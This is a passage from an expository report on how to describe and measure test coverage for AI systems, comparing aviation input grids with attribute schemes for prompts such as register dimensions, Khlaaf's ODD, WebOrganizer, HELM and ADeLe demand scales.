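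Another rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart, such as when one's own aircraft is below the other and descending. Going by the table, this rule removes half of the 192,000 cells, and the altitude limit removes about a fifth of the rest. That leaves 76,416 cells.

Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which holds whatever the pilot does. It is less convincing for the rule about separating aircraft, which assumes that they continue to separate. If the pilot's aircraft is 300 feet below the other and descending gently, with 40 seconds left, a mistaken advisory to climb could create the conflict the program is meant to prevent. A tester would presumably want to know whether the program does that, so deciding which cells are safe to ignore takes judgment even in a domain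 with exact equations.

The team compared the grid with 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations. Those rows fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36 per cent. In the reduced grid, they covered 2,001 of 76,416 cells, or 2.62 per cent. The constraints had therefore removed more than two-thirds of the cells that the simulations covered. Low coverage was expected because nobody had designed the simulations to fill a grid, but it shows that a large data set can still leave most of a grid empty. The data averaged about 300 rows per occupied cell, yet some 74,000 relevant cells had none. The program lists the empty cells, and engineers can turn each into a new simulation.

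Testing every combination is demanding. EASA's guidance also anticipates covering pairs of values, according to the team's other paper. The grid of 192,000 cells has only 11,120 such pairs (3,200 of altitude and own rate, 6,000 of altitude and time, 1,920 of own rate and time). However, a near-collision depends on all three variables together, so tests could cover every pair and still miss the dangerous combinations.

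### What a covered cell leaves open

Stefani and colleagues stress that, as in driving, a covered cell has been tested but is not necessarily safe. They cite an older account of how tests find software faults, in which a test must reach the faulty part of the program, the fault must corrupt the program's internal state, and the corruption must show up in the output. Covering a cell meets only the first condition.

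They also point out that covering the inputs does not guarantee coverage of the model's internal representations. The network may represent encounters in neighbouring cells very differently and those in distant cells similarly. The grid also gives every cell equal weight, however unlikely the encounter. Filtering out improbable cells would save effort, but the developer would need the certification authority to agree.

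A further limit, which matters more for language, is that the method handles only parameters that are continuous or that engineers can put in a meaningful order. "Time of day" qualifies because engineers can translate it into brightness. Purely categorical parameters need separate treatment. Testers can count categories, as the Collins Aerospace project had done with a table of mission patterns against operating environments, but they have no principled way to choose the size of a cell. They can halve a 30-foot altitude interval and check whether the program behaves differently in the two halves, but a category such as "questions about tax" has no midpoint at which to divide it.

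### Speech on the radio

The aviation work closest to language is on air traffic control. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project by the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE. The report tests methods for judging data and models on three cases: a collision-avoidance system for drones, a system that detects damage in photographs of aircraft, and a program that turns controllers' spoken instructions into text.

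The cases differ in how engineers establish the right answer. For collision avoidance, they have lookup tables of correct advice that the model only has to reproduce, so they can check its answer in any cell against the tables. Speech has no such tables, but a person can listen to a recording and write down what the controller said.

MLEAP identifies background noise, speech rate and accent as the main difficulties, and its recordings include English spoken with French and Chinese accents. Noise and speech rate would suit a grid well because they have units and an order, and a program can estimate both from incoming audio. Accent is more like the topic of a prompt. There is no agreed list of accents, people have them to different degrees, and no accent lies usefully halfway between French and Chinese. A system that also transcribed pilots would need the speaker's role as another attribute,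 since a cockpit sounds different from a control room.

The project's target is a word error rate of 10 per cent, whatever the noise, accent or speech rate. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. An average over all recordings cannot show that a system meets this target. If nine-tenths of the speech had an error rate of 5 per cent and the remaining tenth, all in one accent, had 40 per cent, the average would still be within the target, at 8.5 per cent. A tester would have to report the rate for each accent separately, and preferably for each accent at each level of noise.

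A word error rate also treats all words alike. "Speedbird four two one descend flight level two four zero" has ten words. A program that transcribes the ending as "two five zero" has an error rate of 10 per cent, but its transcript puts the aircraft's assigned level a thousand feet too high. EASA's report raises the general problem by asking what 95 per cent accuracy means and how the 5 per cent of errors are distributed, and concludes that technical measures of performance do not always reflect what an industry needs.

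The methods for judging data sets did not help much with speech. Drawing on more than 80 references, the authors identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative, and they tested both academic methods and commercial tools. No tool could isolate even some of the factors, and the results always needed expert interpretation. They still found the methods useful for tables of numbers and for images, and they describe the overall results as encouraging. For speech, they represented recordings as lists of numbers called embeddings, which "did not yield helpful results". Attributes that people had named in advance remained a better guide to what the recordings should contain.

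MLEAP also tried generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how far a model's performance on new data can fall short of its measured performance. In the aviation cases, the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. A developer of a large speech model could not use the bounds to make up for gaps in the test data.

Testers can largely parameterize the language of air traffic control because the profession had already restricted it to prevent misunderstandings between people. International rules give controllers and pilots a standard phraseology, which prescribes words and sentence patterns for routine messages. An instruction to descend, for example, has a call sign, a verb and a level, and speakers pronounce the level digit by digit. A tester can treat the pattern as one attribute and the level as another, with ordered values in known steps,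 much like rainfall or road speed. Accent, noise and speech rate then describe how someone says the sentence.

Phraseology can make an instruction wrong, but it cannot make it impossible, as physics can in a near-collision. An aircraft cannot close 900 feet in 10 seconds, so nobody has to test whether the program can cope with that. But a tired controller can tell an aircraft at flight level 100 to "descend" to flight level 240, and the transcription program should write down exactly what the controller said so that somebody can notice the error. Testers who removed such combinations from their grid would lose some of the cases in which an accurate transcript is most valuable.

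Speakers also depart from standard phraseology when it has no words for what they need to say. The rules call for plain language in those cases, which include many emergencies, such as a sick passenger, smoke with no obvious source, or controls that behave oddly. A test set built from routine traffic would be highly representative but could contain almost none of this language. Its designers could add "plain language" as another value alongside the standard patterns, but that one value would cover most of English.

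## Which dimensions have been proposed for prompts and tasks?

Air traffic phraseology is an extreme case of a register, the linguistic term for a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation. Sermons and recipes are also registers, but their wording isn't enforced. Since the 1960s, linguists have tried to describe registers by a handful of dimensions. They weren't working on safety, but theirs is the oldest attempt at something like an attribute list for text.

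### Field, tenor and mode

In 1964 Michael Halliday and two colleagues proposed three dimensions. *Towards a paradigmatic description of context* (Hasan, 2014) traces their history. Field is what is going on, which in an essay or a seminar mostly means the subject matter. Tenor, which the 1964 book called style, is the relationship between the people involved. Mode is the medium, mainly speech or writing, and the part language plays in the activity. If a nurse types a question about a drug dose into a chatbot, the field is medicine, the tenor is a professional asking for information, and the mode is typed dialogue.

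Halliday and his colleagues thought it best to define a register as the product of the three dimensions, so that a text has the features that go with its particular field, tenor and mode. This is very nearly the idea of a cell. But they thought tenor "unlikely ever to yield clearly defined, discrete registers".

The other two have not worked much better. Hasan, who worked in Halliday's tradition, writes that after half a century the tradition still has no dependable criteria for recognising the relevant features of either the situation or the text. She attributes this partly to the original definitions. "Activity", for example, sometimes means the whole event and sometimes only the talking, which makes field and mode hard to separate. In an interview, interviewing could be either what is going on (field) or the role that language plays (mode).

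The three dimensions have been more useful to people who produce text than to people who classify it. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) explains that researchers who build text generators can set field, tenor and mode by hand and then work out what wording should follow. A tester could do the same by deciding on "medicine, worried parent to doctor, typed" and writing prompts to match. The operator of a live model, by contrast, has only the prompt and would have to infer the three values from it, a problem Hasan considers unsolved.

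### Dimensions found by counting

Douglas Biber started from the text instead. For a book published in 1988, he counted 67 linguistic features, mostly word-level ones such as pronouns and passive verbs, in each text of a collection of English speech and writing. Each text then becomes a point in a space with 67 axes. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds groups of features that tend to rise and fall together across the texts, but it cannot explain why they do. In the chapter *Textual dimensions in speech and writing*, Biber assumes that features occur together because they serve a shared communicative function, and he names each group, or dimension, after the function that seems to fit.

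One dimension runs from "involved" to "informational", with chatty conversation near one end and dense official prose near the other. Another runs from narrative to non-narrative. To place a text on a dimension, an analyst first converts each count to a standard score,

z = (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation,

and then adds the scores of the features that mark one end and subtracts those that mark the other. Take a toy dimension with contractions and pronouns at the involved end and nouns and long words at the informational end. A message that scores 1.5 and 1.0 on the first two and −1.0 and −0.5 on the others gets 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 4.0, which is well toward the involved end.

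Unlike most labels for text, these scores are ordered, and a program can compute them from the text alone. The ordering lets a tester try the extremes and some points in between. *Neurobiber* (2025) presents a fast tool for extracting such features.

Two studies suggest that a description of the situation captures a good deal about the text produced in it, whoever produces it and in whatever language. Gracheva (2023) compared 112 speakers from a range of social backgrounds across seven registers and found that social and individual characteristics did not help to explain functional variation between texts. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) used comparable collections of text to test whether the link between situation and wording holds outside English, and found that it does.

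Different analysts can still produce different lists. The psychologist Arthur Graesser and coauthors applied Biber's method to the same texts but used 236 features of language and cohesion (how a text holds together). They also found six dimensions, but their list differed from Biber's and included "topic consistency versus topic variation". The choice is not arbitrary, because narrative versus non-narrative appears in both lists and Argamon reports that Biber's original dimensions have emerged again from quite varied collections. But a regulator would still have to pick one list to get a denominator for a coverage figure.

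Prompts are also often too short for this kind of counting. One contraction in a twelve-word question gives a rate of 83 per thousand words, and removing it drops the rate to zero.

A more serious problem for testing is that the dimensions describe how someone writes, while a safe answer may depend on a detail that doesn't affect the style. Changing 70 to 7 in "How much paracetamol can I give someone who weighs 70 kilos?" doesn't change the question's score on any of Biber's dimensions, or its field, tenor or mode. But the right dose for someone who weighs 70 kilos could be dangerous for someone who weighs 7.

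Analysts who prefer categories to continuous scores need people to agree on which category a text belongs to, and Argamon warns that this is not always easy to achieve. In *Beyond the English Web* (2021), annotators sorted French and Swedish web pages into eight main registers, such as narrative, and about 30 narrower ones. Their agreement before discussing differences was 78 per cent for French and 84 per cent for Swedish, measured by the F1 score, which here compares the labels that two people gave to the same pages. They could give a page several labels if it shared features of several registers, and they put pages on which they never agreed into a separate class. This is sensible for describing the web, but a coverage figure needs every input to belong to exactly one cell, and a page with two labels belongs to two.

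### Khlaaf's ODD for AI

The ODD for AI that Khlaaf proposed in March 2023, in a paper that appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026, has five categories:

- application or domain, with 17 examples such as health, law and finance
- users and agents, meaning everyone from the end user to the people who label training data or appear in it
- vector, the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, the source code or the interface
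- protected characteristics, such as age, race, disability and language
- assets, meaning what an organisation stands to lose, including data, computing power and money

Application divides the assessment work more than any other dimension, because Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors cannot reuse one application's result for another, since a risk's source and consequences may differ between them. For example, a made-up quotation is embarrassing in a school essay but can get a lawyer sanctioned in a court filing.

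Within an application, assessors work through all the categories and subcategories and look for hazards that could arise from interactions among them. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards and rate it again. Khlaaf does not specify how to estimate likelihood for a learned system, and says that this needs new techniques.

One of Khlaaf's sample entries concerns a program that examines skin for cancer. The hazard is that the training data do not properly represent some groups of people, and the trigger is using the program on someone who is not white. The application is human health, the user is an end user, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race and the asset is data. The possible effect is that the program misses a cancer or calls it benign. She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as probable.

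This entry is useful because an assessor who filled it in would know what to fix. But only the patient's skin tone varies from one use of the program to the next, and the other fields describe the deployment. Suppose a clinic offers a language model to answer questions about moles. Under the scheme, its application is health, its users are end users, and everything they type is "input data", a single subcategory of vector. One patient writes that a mole has been bleeding for a month, and another asks whether moles run in families. Both prompts get the same description, although the first patient should see a doctor this week.

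Two more of Khlaaf's entries involve no user prompt. One is a numerical error that makes an automated vehicle accelerate, and the other is distress among people who label hateful text. Categories this broad are reasonable because a risk assessment should include such hazards. They can help to state which deployment a safety claim covers, but testers cannot work out from them which prompts to write.

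The categories also overlap, as Khlaaf acknowledges. For example, data appears under both vector and assets. This overlap adds a few minutes to an assessor's work when the categories are used as a checklist, but in a grid it would create cells that duplicate or contradict each other.

### Topic by format

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) classifies web pages rather than prompts, to help choose better training data for language models. Its scheme, WebOrganizer, is still a good test of whether a grid can cover unrestricted text. The grid has 576 cells, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. The topic is what a page is about, such as health or games, and the format is its style, purpose and origin, such as a tutorial, a news article or a user review.

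Wettig and colleagues drafted their categories starting from existing web directories, then had a large language model classify sample pages. They changed the categories where the model's classifications were uncertain. For instance, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model could not reliably distinguish them. They also wrote rules for borderline cases. Financial crime counts as finance rather than crime, music counts as entertainment unless the writer treats it as art, and a detailed description of a tourist destination belongs under history. Such rules make labelling more consistent, but other people could have made them differently. Wettig and colleagues say that there are many valid ways to divide up the web and that theirs is not definitive.

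The two attributes turn out to be nearly independent. The team measured their overlap with normalised mutual information,

NMI = 2I(T;F) / (H(T) + H(F)),

where I(T;F) is how much a page's topic reveals about its format, and H(T) and H(F) measure how varied the topics and formats are. The result is 0 if the topic reveals nothing about the format and 1 if each determines the other. For these web pages it was about 0.10. Neither attribute is redundant, then, which is a point in favour of the scheme. It also means that testers could not expect to discard many of the cells. Rules about how aircraft move removed more than half of the aviation grid, but people write almost every kind of document about almost every subject.

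The large model gave at least 75 per cent probability to one topic for 86 per cent of pages, and to one format for 79 per cent. So between 21 and 35 per cent of pages had at least one doubtful label, depending on how much the doubtful cases overlapped. The team then trained small classifiers to imitate the large model. On the pages where the large model was confident, the classifiers matched its topic 93.5 per cent of the time and its format 91.8 per cent. If their errors are independent, they matched both on about 86 per cent of these easier pages. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that the labels are reliable than agreement between people would be.

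Training experiments by Wettig and colleagues also hint at how much pages in the same cell differ. The team trained small language models on different selections of pages and scored them on nine benchmarks. Selecting pages with FineWeb-Edu, a filter for educational value, raised the average score from 51.6 to 54.2 per cent. When the team copied only the filter's mix of topics and formats and picked pages at random within each cell, they kept 84 per cent of the improvement. For another filter, DCLM-fasttext, the same procedure kept only 35 per cent, so most of that filter's benefit came from choosing particular pages within cells. The experiments measure how useful pages are for training, which may have little to do with how a model responds to a prompt. Still, they suggest that two attributes can capture most of what matters for one purpose but miss most of it for another.

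### Templates, working time and tools

In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) describe each test by four facets: the software under test, the goal, the oracle (the check that decides whether an output is acceptable) and the inputs. The categories in the inputs facet are ways of changing a prompt, rather than topics or languages. Syntactic variations alter the wording or layout but keep the meaning, while semantic variations change the meaning. A tester can use these variations to explore prompts similar to a given one, but they do not show how many distinct groups of similar prompts there are.

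Their paper does contain a small example of complete parameterization. Developers often write prompt templates with gaps, such as a request for code that reads a given file type in a given programming language. With ten file types and ten languages, this template has 100 possible prompts, and a tester could run them all. This is possible because the developer has written everything except the contents of the two gaps. If one gap accepted whatever the user typed, the number of possible prompts would be unlimited. Dobslaw and colleagues add that in a long conversation, later inputs often depend on the model's earlier outputs, so testers cannot always fill the gaps in advance.

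Other researchers have set aside the wording of a request and measured the size of the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human working time and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With h at two hours and β at 1, the model would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones.

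Unlike topic, working time has a unit and an order, and it predicts success. But it is a rough measure, because an hour of tedious copying counts the same as an hour of hard mathematics. Some researchers prefer to rate tasks by demand level, meaning how much of each ability they require. Working time is also hard to know in advance. "Find out why the website is slow" might take ten minutes or three days, and often nobody can tell which until the work is done. Prompt length is known immediately, but it doesn't measure working time, since a one-line request can start a month of work and a prompt with a hundred-page attachment may only ask for a one-line summary.

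For agents, the most important attributes may lie outside the text. Dobslaw and colleagues count the connection to external tools as part of the software's configuration, along with settings such as the one that controls randomness. On their account, a model with access to a mailbox is a different system from the same model without it, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. A tester can still include tool access in the grid, but varying it changes the system being tested, much as changing the vehicle would in a driving test.

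Tool access is also only partly ordered. Ten tools that an operator can switch on or off separately give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. A set that contains every tool in another set, plus others, is clearly more powerful, but there is no obvious way to rank a model that can send email against one that can make payments.

Autonomy is a separate dimension, because two agents with the same tools present different risks if one needs approval before each action and the other works unsupervised overnight. Driving engineers grade autonomy with numbered levels of automation. For AI, Khlaaf's scheme lists nine roles that a "human in the loop" might have, from correcting the system to merely slowing it down, and she warns that leaving the role vague obscures the risks. An attribute that recorded only whether a person was involved would have this problem.

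### Five candidates compared

The most obvious attributes for a general-purpose model are topic, language, intent (what the user wants to achieve), length (how long the task takes a human) and tool access. Entries without a named source are judgments.

| Attribute | Values | Who can read them | Ordered? | Do annotators agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | As many as the designer likes; WebOrganizer has 24 | A person or a classifier, from the text | No | Mostly, for broad topics; the labelling model of Wettig and colleagues was confident on 86% of web pages |
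| Language | Thousands, plus dialects and mixtures | Software, from the text, except when it is very short | Not in itself, but testers can rank languages by the amount of training text | Almost always for text in one language, less so for mixtures |
| Intent | No natural limit | Only the user, for certain | No | Partly; annotators in *Beyond the English Web* reached 78% and 84% on registers, which are easier to see than private purposes |
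| Length | Seconds to months | Someone who has done the task; others can estimate | Yes | Probably on whether it takes minutes or days, less on the exact time |
| Tool access | Every set of available tools | The operator, from the settings | Partly | No annotators needed |

Tool access rates best, and language is nearly as good. Topic is workable if everyone uses the same list of topics and the same rules for borderline cases. Length has the most clearly ordered values of the five, but its timing is the least convenient because the true value is usually known only after the work is finished. Intent rates worst in every column, but it is worth keeping because the same chemistry question can come from a student or a poisoner.

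Rainfall has a unit, its values can be ordered, and an instrument can measure it while the system is running. None of the five dimensions has all three properties. Length has a unit and values that can be ordered, and tool access has something like the instrument.

### A grid of 200,000 cells

A concrete grid makes it easier to see what these attributes could do in practice. Suppose that a developer describes prompts by:

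- 20 topics, such as health, law, cooking and software
- 50 languages
- 10 intents, such as learning a fact, getting advice, drafting a text and fixing something that is broken
- 5 lengths: under 5 minutes of skilled human work, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, 2 to 8 hours, and more than 8 hours
- 4 tool settings: no tools, tools that only read, tools that can change things inside an isolated workspace, and tools that can act outside it, for example by sending email

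This gives 20 × 50 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 200,000 cells, such as "health, Portuguese, getting advice, under 5 minutes, no tools".

The number is reasonable, close to the 192,000 cells of the aviation grid, but each cell covers much more. An aviation cell was 30 feet high and one second long. The Portuguese health cell contains every possible short request for medical advice in Portuguese, including both paracetamol questions.

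The developer's grid also leaves out a lot. Its topic attribute is roughly Halliday's field, but no attribute corresponds to tenor, so a doctor and a frightened parent who ask about the same fever are in the same cell. The grid also has no attribute for attached documents or for what the user said earlier in the conversation. Adding autonomy, with three levels of supervision, would bring the total to 600,000 cells.

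Labelling errors also compound across dimensions. Suppose software labels the topic correctly for 93 per cent of prompts, the language for 99 per cent, the intent for 80 per cent and the length for 70 per cent, and the operator always knows the tool setting. If the errors are independent, the software puts only about 52 per cent of prompts into the right cell. These errors matter less for a test set, because testers can write prompts for chosen cells and check them by hand. They matter a great deal to an operator who wants to know which cells real users are in, or who has promised to keep the model out of some of them.

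## How do evaluation suites classify tasks and abilities?

The grid of 200,000 cells is only an illustration, but teams that evaluate language models also have to decide which kinds of prompt to test. They mostly use benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a way of scoring the answers. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tried to place benchmarks within a classification of everything people might ask a model to do. Their suite, HELM, came out in the same month as ChatGPT, and the 30 models it compared are long obsolete, but its classification is less dated.

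### A task, a domain and a language

HELM calls one use of a model a scenario, but it is more like a cell in a table than a driving scenario. Each scenario combines a task, such as summarizing, with a domain and a language. The domain is the kind of text involved, defined by what the text is (news, fiction, tweets), who wrote it or is its subject, and when it was written. The paper's examples include answering questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes in English and detecting toxic language in Egyptian tweets in Arabic.

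HELM tested neither of these. The team chose its tasks by starting from the subject areas of a large 2022 computational linguistics conference. It removed tasks that did not suit a text-only English model, then kept the ones it thought users would meet directly. That left question answering, information retrieval, summarization, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, and the team added "miscellaneous text classification" to cover some of the rest. It found no comparable list of domains, so it tried to vary the domain when picking datasets for each task. The resulting 16 core scenarios are all in English, and nine of them are question answering.

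Liang and colleagues aimed to cover tasks, domains and languages separately, not in combination. This is a weaker standard than covering pairs of values. They acknowledge that this approach can miss important interactions, such as how well models detect toxicity in text by people from marginalized groups.

HELM scores each scenario on up to seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typos, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team wanted measures other than accuracy to count in every scenario, but its access to the models limited what it could measure. It measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of 16 scenarios and seven metrics.

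Before HELM, developers and researchers had tested the average model on 17.9 per cent of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no test dataset in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0 per cent and tested every model under the same conditions, which made models much easier to compare. However, the 96.0 per cent measures coverage only of the 16 core scenarios, which the HELM team chose itself.

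Liang and colleagues acknowledge that HELM had no clinical, financial, educational or customer-service text, could not compare users by age or social class, and left out newer uses such as writing advertising copy. It also did not measure planning or the user's experience, among other abilities and qualities.

A deeper problem is that the domain part of the scheme has no natural list of values. Road engineers can disagree about whether a slip road deserves its own category, but their list of road types is far more settled than any list of kinds of text, kinds of author and periods. Liang and colleagues agree that tasks, domains and languages can all be divided more coarsely or more finely. They suggest that someone could list the values for each part of the domain and take every combination, but they did not do so. They argue that even a rough structure makes omissions visible, which is a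 good reason to have one and probably explains why their list of gaps is so specific. However, a rough structure doesn't provide a total against which to measure coverage. They also doubt that anyone could list all the tasks, because people think of some tasks only after a technology makes them possible. Work that an agent carries out over several hours is a good example.

Stanford has since expanded HELM from one suite into a family of leaderboards, including separate ones for safety and medicine. The medical leaderboard, MedHELM, has its own list of clinical tasks, drawn up with clinicians. Narrowing the domain made a more specific list possible, much as Khlaaf would have predicted.

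### Rating what a question demands

HELM's labels describe the kind of task but not its difficulty. "What is 7 + 5?" and an olympiad problem can have the same task, domain and language labels. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the level of various abilities and kinds of knowledge that each item demands. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

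There are 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge: natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences, social sciences and everyday life. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make an item harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, where a model might have memorized it. Volume is based on how long the item would take a competent person, much like METR's working time.

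Volume is separate because a long item gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a question contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each addition right 98 per cent of the time will get all ten right about 82 per cent of the time, even though ten additions require no more arithmetic skill than one.

Each scale has a rubric that defines the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three example items for each. One puzzle in the paper states that every A is a B, every D is an E, some Bs are Cs, and no C is a D, then asks what follows about A and E. The correct answer is that nothing follows. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. It would presumably also be level 0 for knowledge of the natural sciences, since the letters don't stand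 for anything in particular. The "Sally-Anne" test, in which a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Every item also gets a score for unguessability, which is the chance that a random guess would be wrong. A multiple-choice question with four options scores 75 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. They call the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The ratings show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on most of the other scales. In a later defence of the method, the ADeLe Team compares what 14 benchmarks are said to measure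 with what their ratings suggest they measure, and finds no overlap for nine of them. The exact count depends on how strictly the team defines "measure", but the result is a reason not to choose a benchmark for a "reasoning" cell by its name alone.

### From ratings to predictions

Demand levels describe items. To describe a model on the same scales, Zhou and colleagues run it on the rated items and look at one scale at a time. At each level of, say, natural-science knowledge, they keep only the items whose other ratings are no higher, so that this scale is likely to be what makes them hard. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level. In simplified form it is

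p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − θ))),

where d is the demand level, k controls how steeply success falls, and θ is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model, had an ability of 4.3 for natural-science knowledge. With k = 1, a value chosen here for illustration, it would succeed on about 79 per cent of items at level 3 and 33 per cent at level 5. The 18 abilities together make up the model's ability profile.

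An average score depends much more on the mix of questions than an ability does. Llama got 62 per cent of the natural-science items right. If someone had added hundreds of copies of each level 5 item, Llama's average would have fallen below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would have stayed the same. This addresses the problem that the two testers had with cats and dogs.

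The estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale. To make sure the curves eventually fall, the team adds an invented data point with no success at level 20 and gives it half the total weight in the fit. If a model still succeeds on more than half of the hardest items, its estimated ability is largely an extrapolation toward that point.

A profile can also explain individual failures. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item requires more of the second ability than the model has. For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues train an "assessor" for each model, a small program that takes an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compare this assessor with two that work from the item's text, one that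 uses embeddings and one that is a version of Llama they trained to predict success.

Each assessor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item the model got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

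| Assessor | Items from familiar tasks | Items from unfamiliar tasks | Items from unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Trained Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, an assessor trained on the 19 numbers does as well as a language model given the whole question, and it trains in four seconds instead of 300 hours. The advantage of using the numbers grows as the items become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the embeddings do slightly worse than guessing.

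These results are the best evidence so far that testers can use a fixed list of attributes to learn something about prompts they have not tried. A developer could use the predictions to define a domain by letting a model answer only when its estimated chance of success is at least 95 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues mention uses of this kind. The developer would have to be cautious, because the estimates were off by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks but by nearly 4 for unfamiliar benchmarks. If prompts with an estimate of 95 per cent really had a success rate of 91 per cent, the model would fail almost twice as often as the developer expected.

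### Can a language model do the rating?

GPT-4o rated the items, so if it is wrong about what makes a question hard, the scales will be wrong in the same way.

To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues had five people apply the rubrics to a sample of items. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. They then settled their differences through the Delphi method, a structured procedure for reaching consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86. The preprint calls this last figure an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another. If it is a rank correlation, it would stay high even if GPT-4o rated every item one level above the people. An assessor trained on the same ratings could compensate for such a shift, but a regulator who approved a model for "level 3 and below" would be approving something different from what the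 rubric says.

Zhou and colleagues also reply that there is no true level to compare with and that human raters are not a gold standard. On this view, the ratings are trustworthy if they predict success. This is reasonable, but the test may be circular, because GPT-4o supplied the ratings and was also one of the 15 models tested, where it was the most predictable on familiar tasks. However, it was also the most predictable for the other two assessors, which did not use its ratings, so the result is unlikely to arise simply because GPT-4o's ratings predict its own mistakes better than those of other models.

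### Is 18 the right number?

Another group could have chosen different scales. The OECD published its own in 2025 and has experts assign the levels to AI systems directly. Some researchers have instead used factor analysis, the method behind Biber's dimensions of register, to find abilities in models' test scores. According to the ADeLe Team, one such study found three abilities, another found one, and a related method produced two. The team argues that such differences are to be expected when the population of models keeps changing. An ability that every current model has, or that none has, explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis will not find it.

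The team responds to the criticism that its scales are arbitrary by arguing that the initial choice matters little if the ratings predict performance. The preprint supports this, since an assessor with only the six most useful scales predicted about as well as one with all of them. But two testers whose scales predict equally well could still report very different coverage, because the number of scales determines how many cells there are to cover. Six scales with six levels each give 6⁶ = 46,656 cells, and 18 give 6¹⁸, or about 100 trillion.

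Testers also can't discard many of those cells. Several of the demands tend to rise together, but Zhou and colleagues see no sign that any combination is impossible. They think some are simply rare in the benchmarks they used. The scales are still usable because their levels, unlike topics and intents, have an order. An assessor can therefore use results from nearby cells to estimate success in a cell that has no items.

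### The items are exam questions

All 16,108 items come from existing benchmarks, mostly ones presented at AI conferences in 2024, so the collection represents what researchers test, not necessarily what people ask. Most of the items have a definite right answer. About 300 involve other people's minds enough to be useful on the scale for that ability, and very few reach level 5. Few items involve agents that have to adapt to events.

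Zhou and colleagues chose the items this way because they also wanted to find out what existing benchmarks measure. They expect a more varied collection to make predictions for unfamiliar benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones, which is plausible but still a hypothesis. For now, predictions worsen most on unfamiliar benchmarks for the models that reason at length before answering. The AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. The team attributes part of this to the shortage of very hard items, since it is difficult to learn where a model fails from questions that it mostly gets right.

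Models released since then are far stronger than o1, so the shortage is now worse. Zhou and colleagues plan to keep the present rubrics and apply a second set, from 5 to 10+, to items that reach the top of the first, so old ratings would keep their meaning. Driving engineers have never had to extend a scale this way, because how heavy rain gets doesn't depend on how good cars are.

### Using the ratings to choose tests

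Running a model on a large benchmark is expensive, and developers often want to rerun it after each change. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, use demand levels to pick a small set of items to represent the rest. They rate every item on 16 of the scales, group items with similar ratings, and test one item from each group. They then estimate the full score by combining predictions based on the demand levels with an average of the results that gives more weight to items from larger groups. Earlier methods chose items using the results of hundreds of other models, so they could not work on a new benchmark.

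On a collection of 28,659 items, estimates from about 70 items chosen this way were off by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for the same number of randomly chosen items. With twice as many items, random choice did just as well (2.7 points against 2.8), and the two stayed close with larger samples. The ratings made more difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, where they reduced the error for a 1 per cent sample from 5.3 points to 3.5, but this test used only six models.

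The ratings therefore help most when testers can run very few items or have no earlier results. But the goal is to estimate an average over the whole benchmark, and a set of 70 items can do that well without including any from a rare and dangerous part of it.

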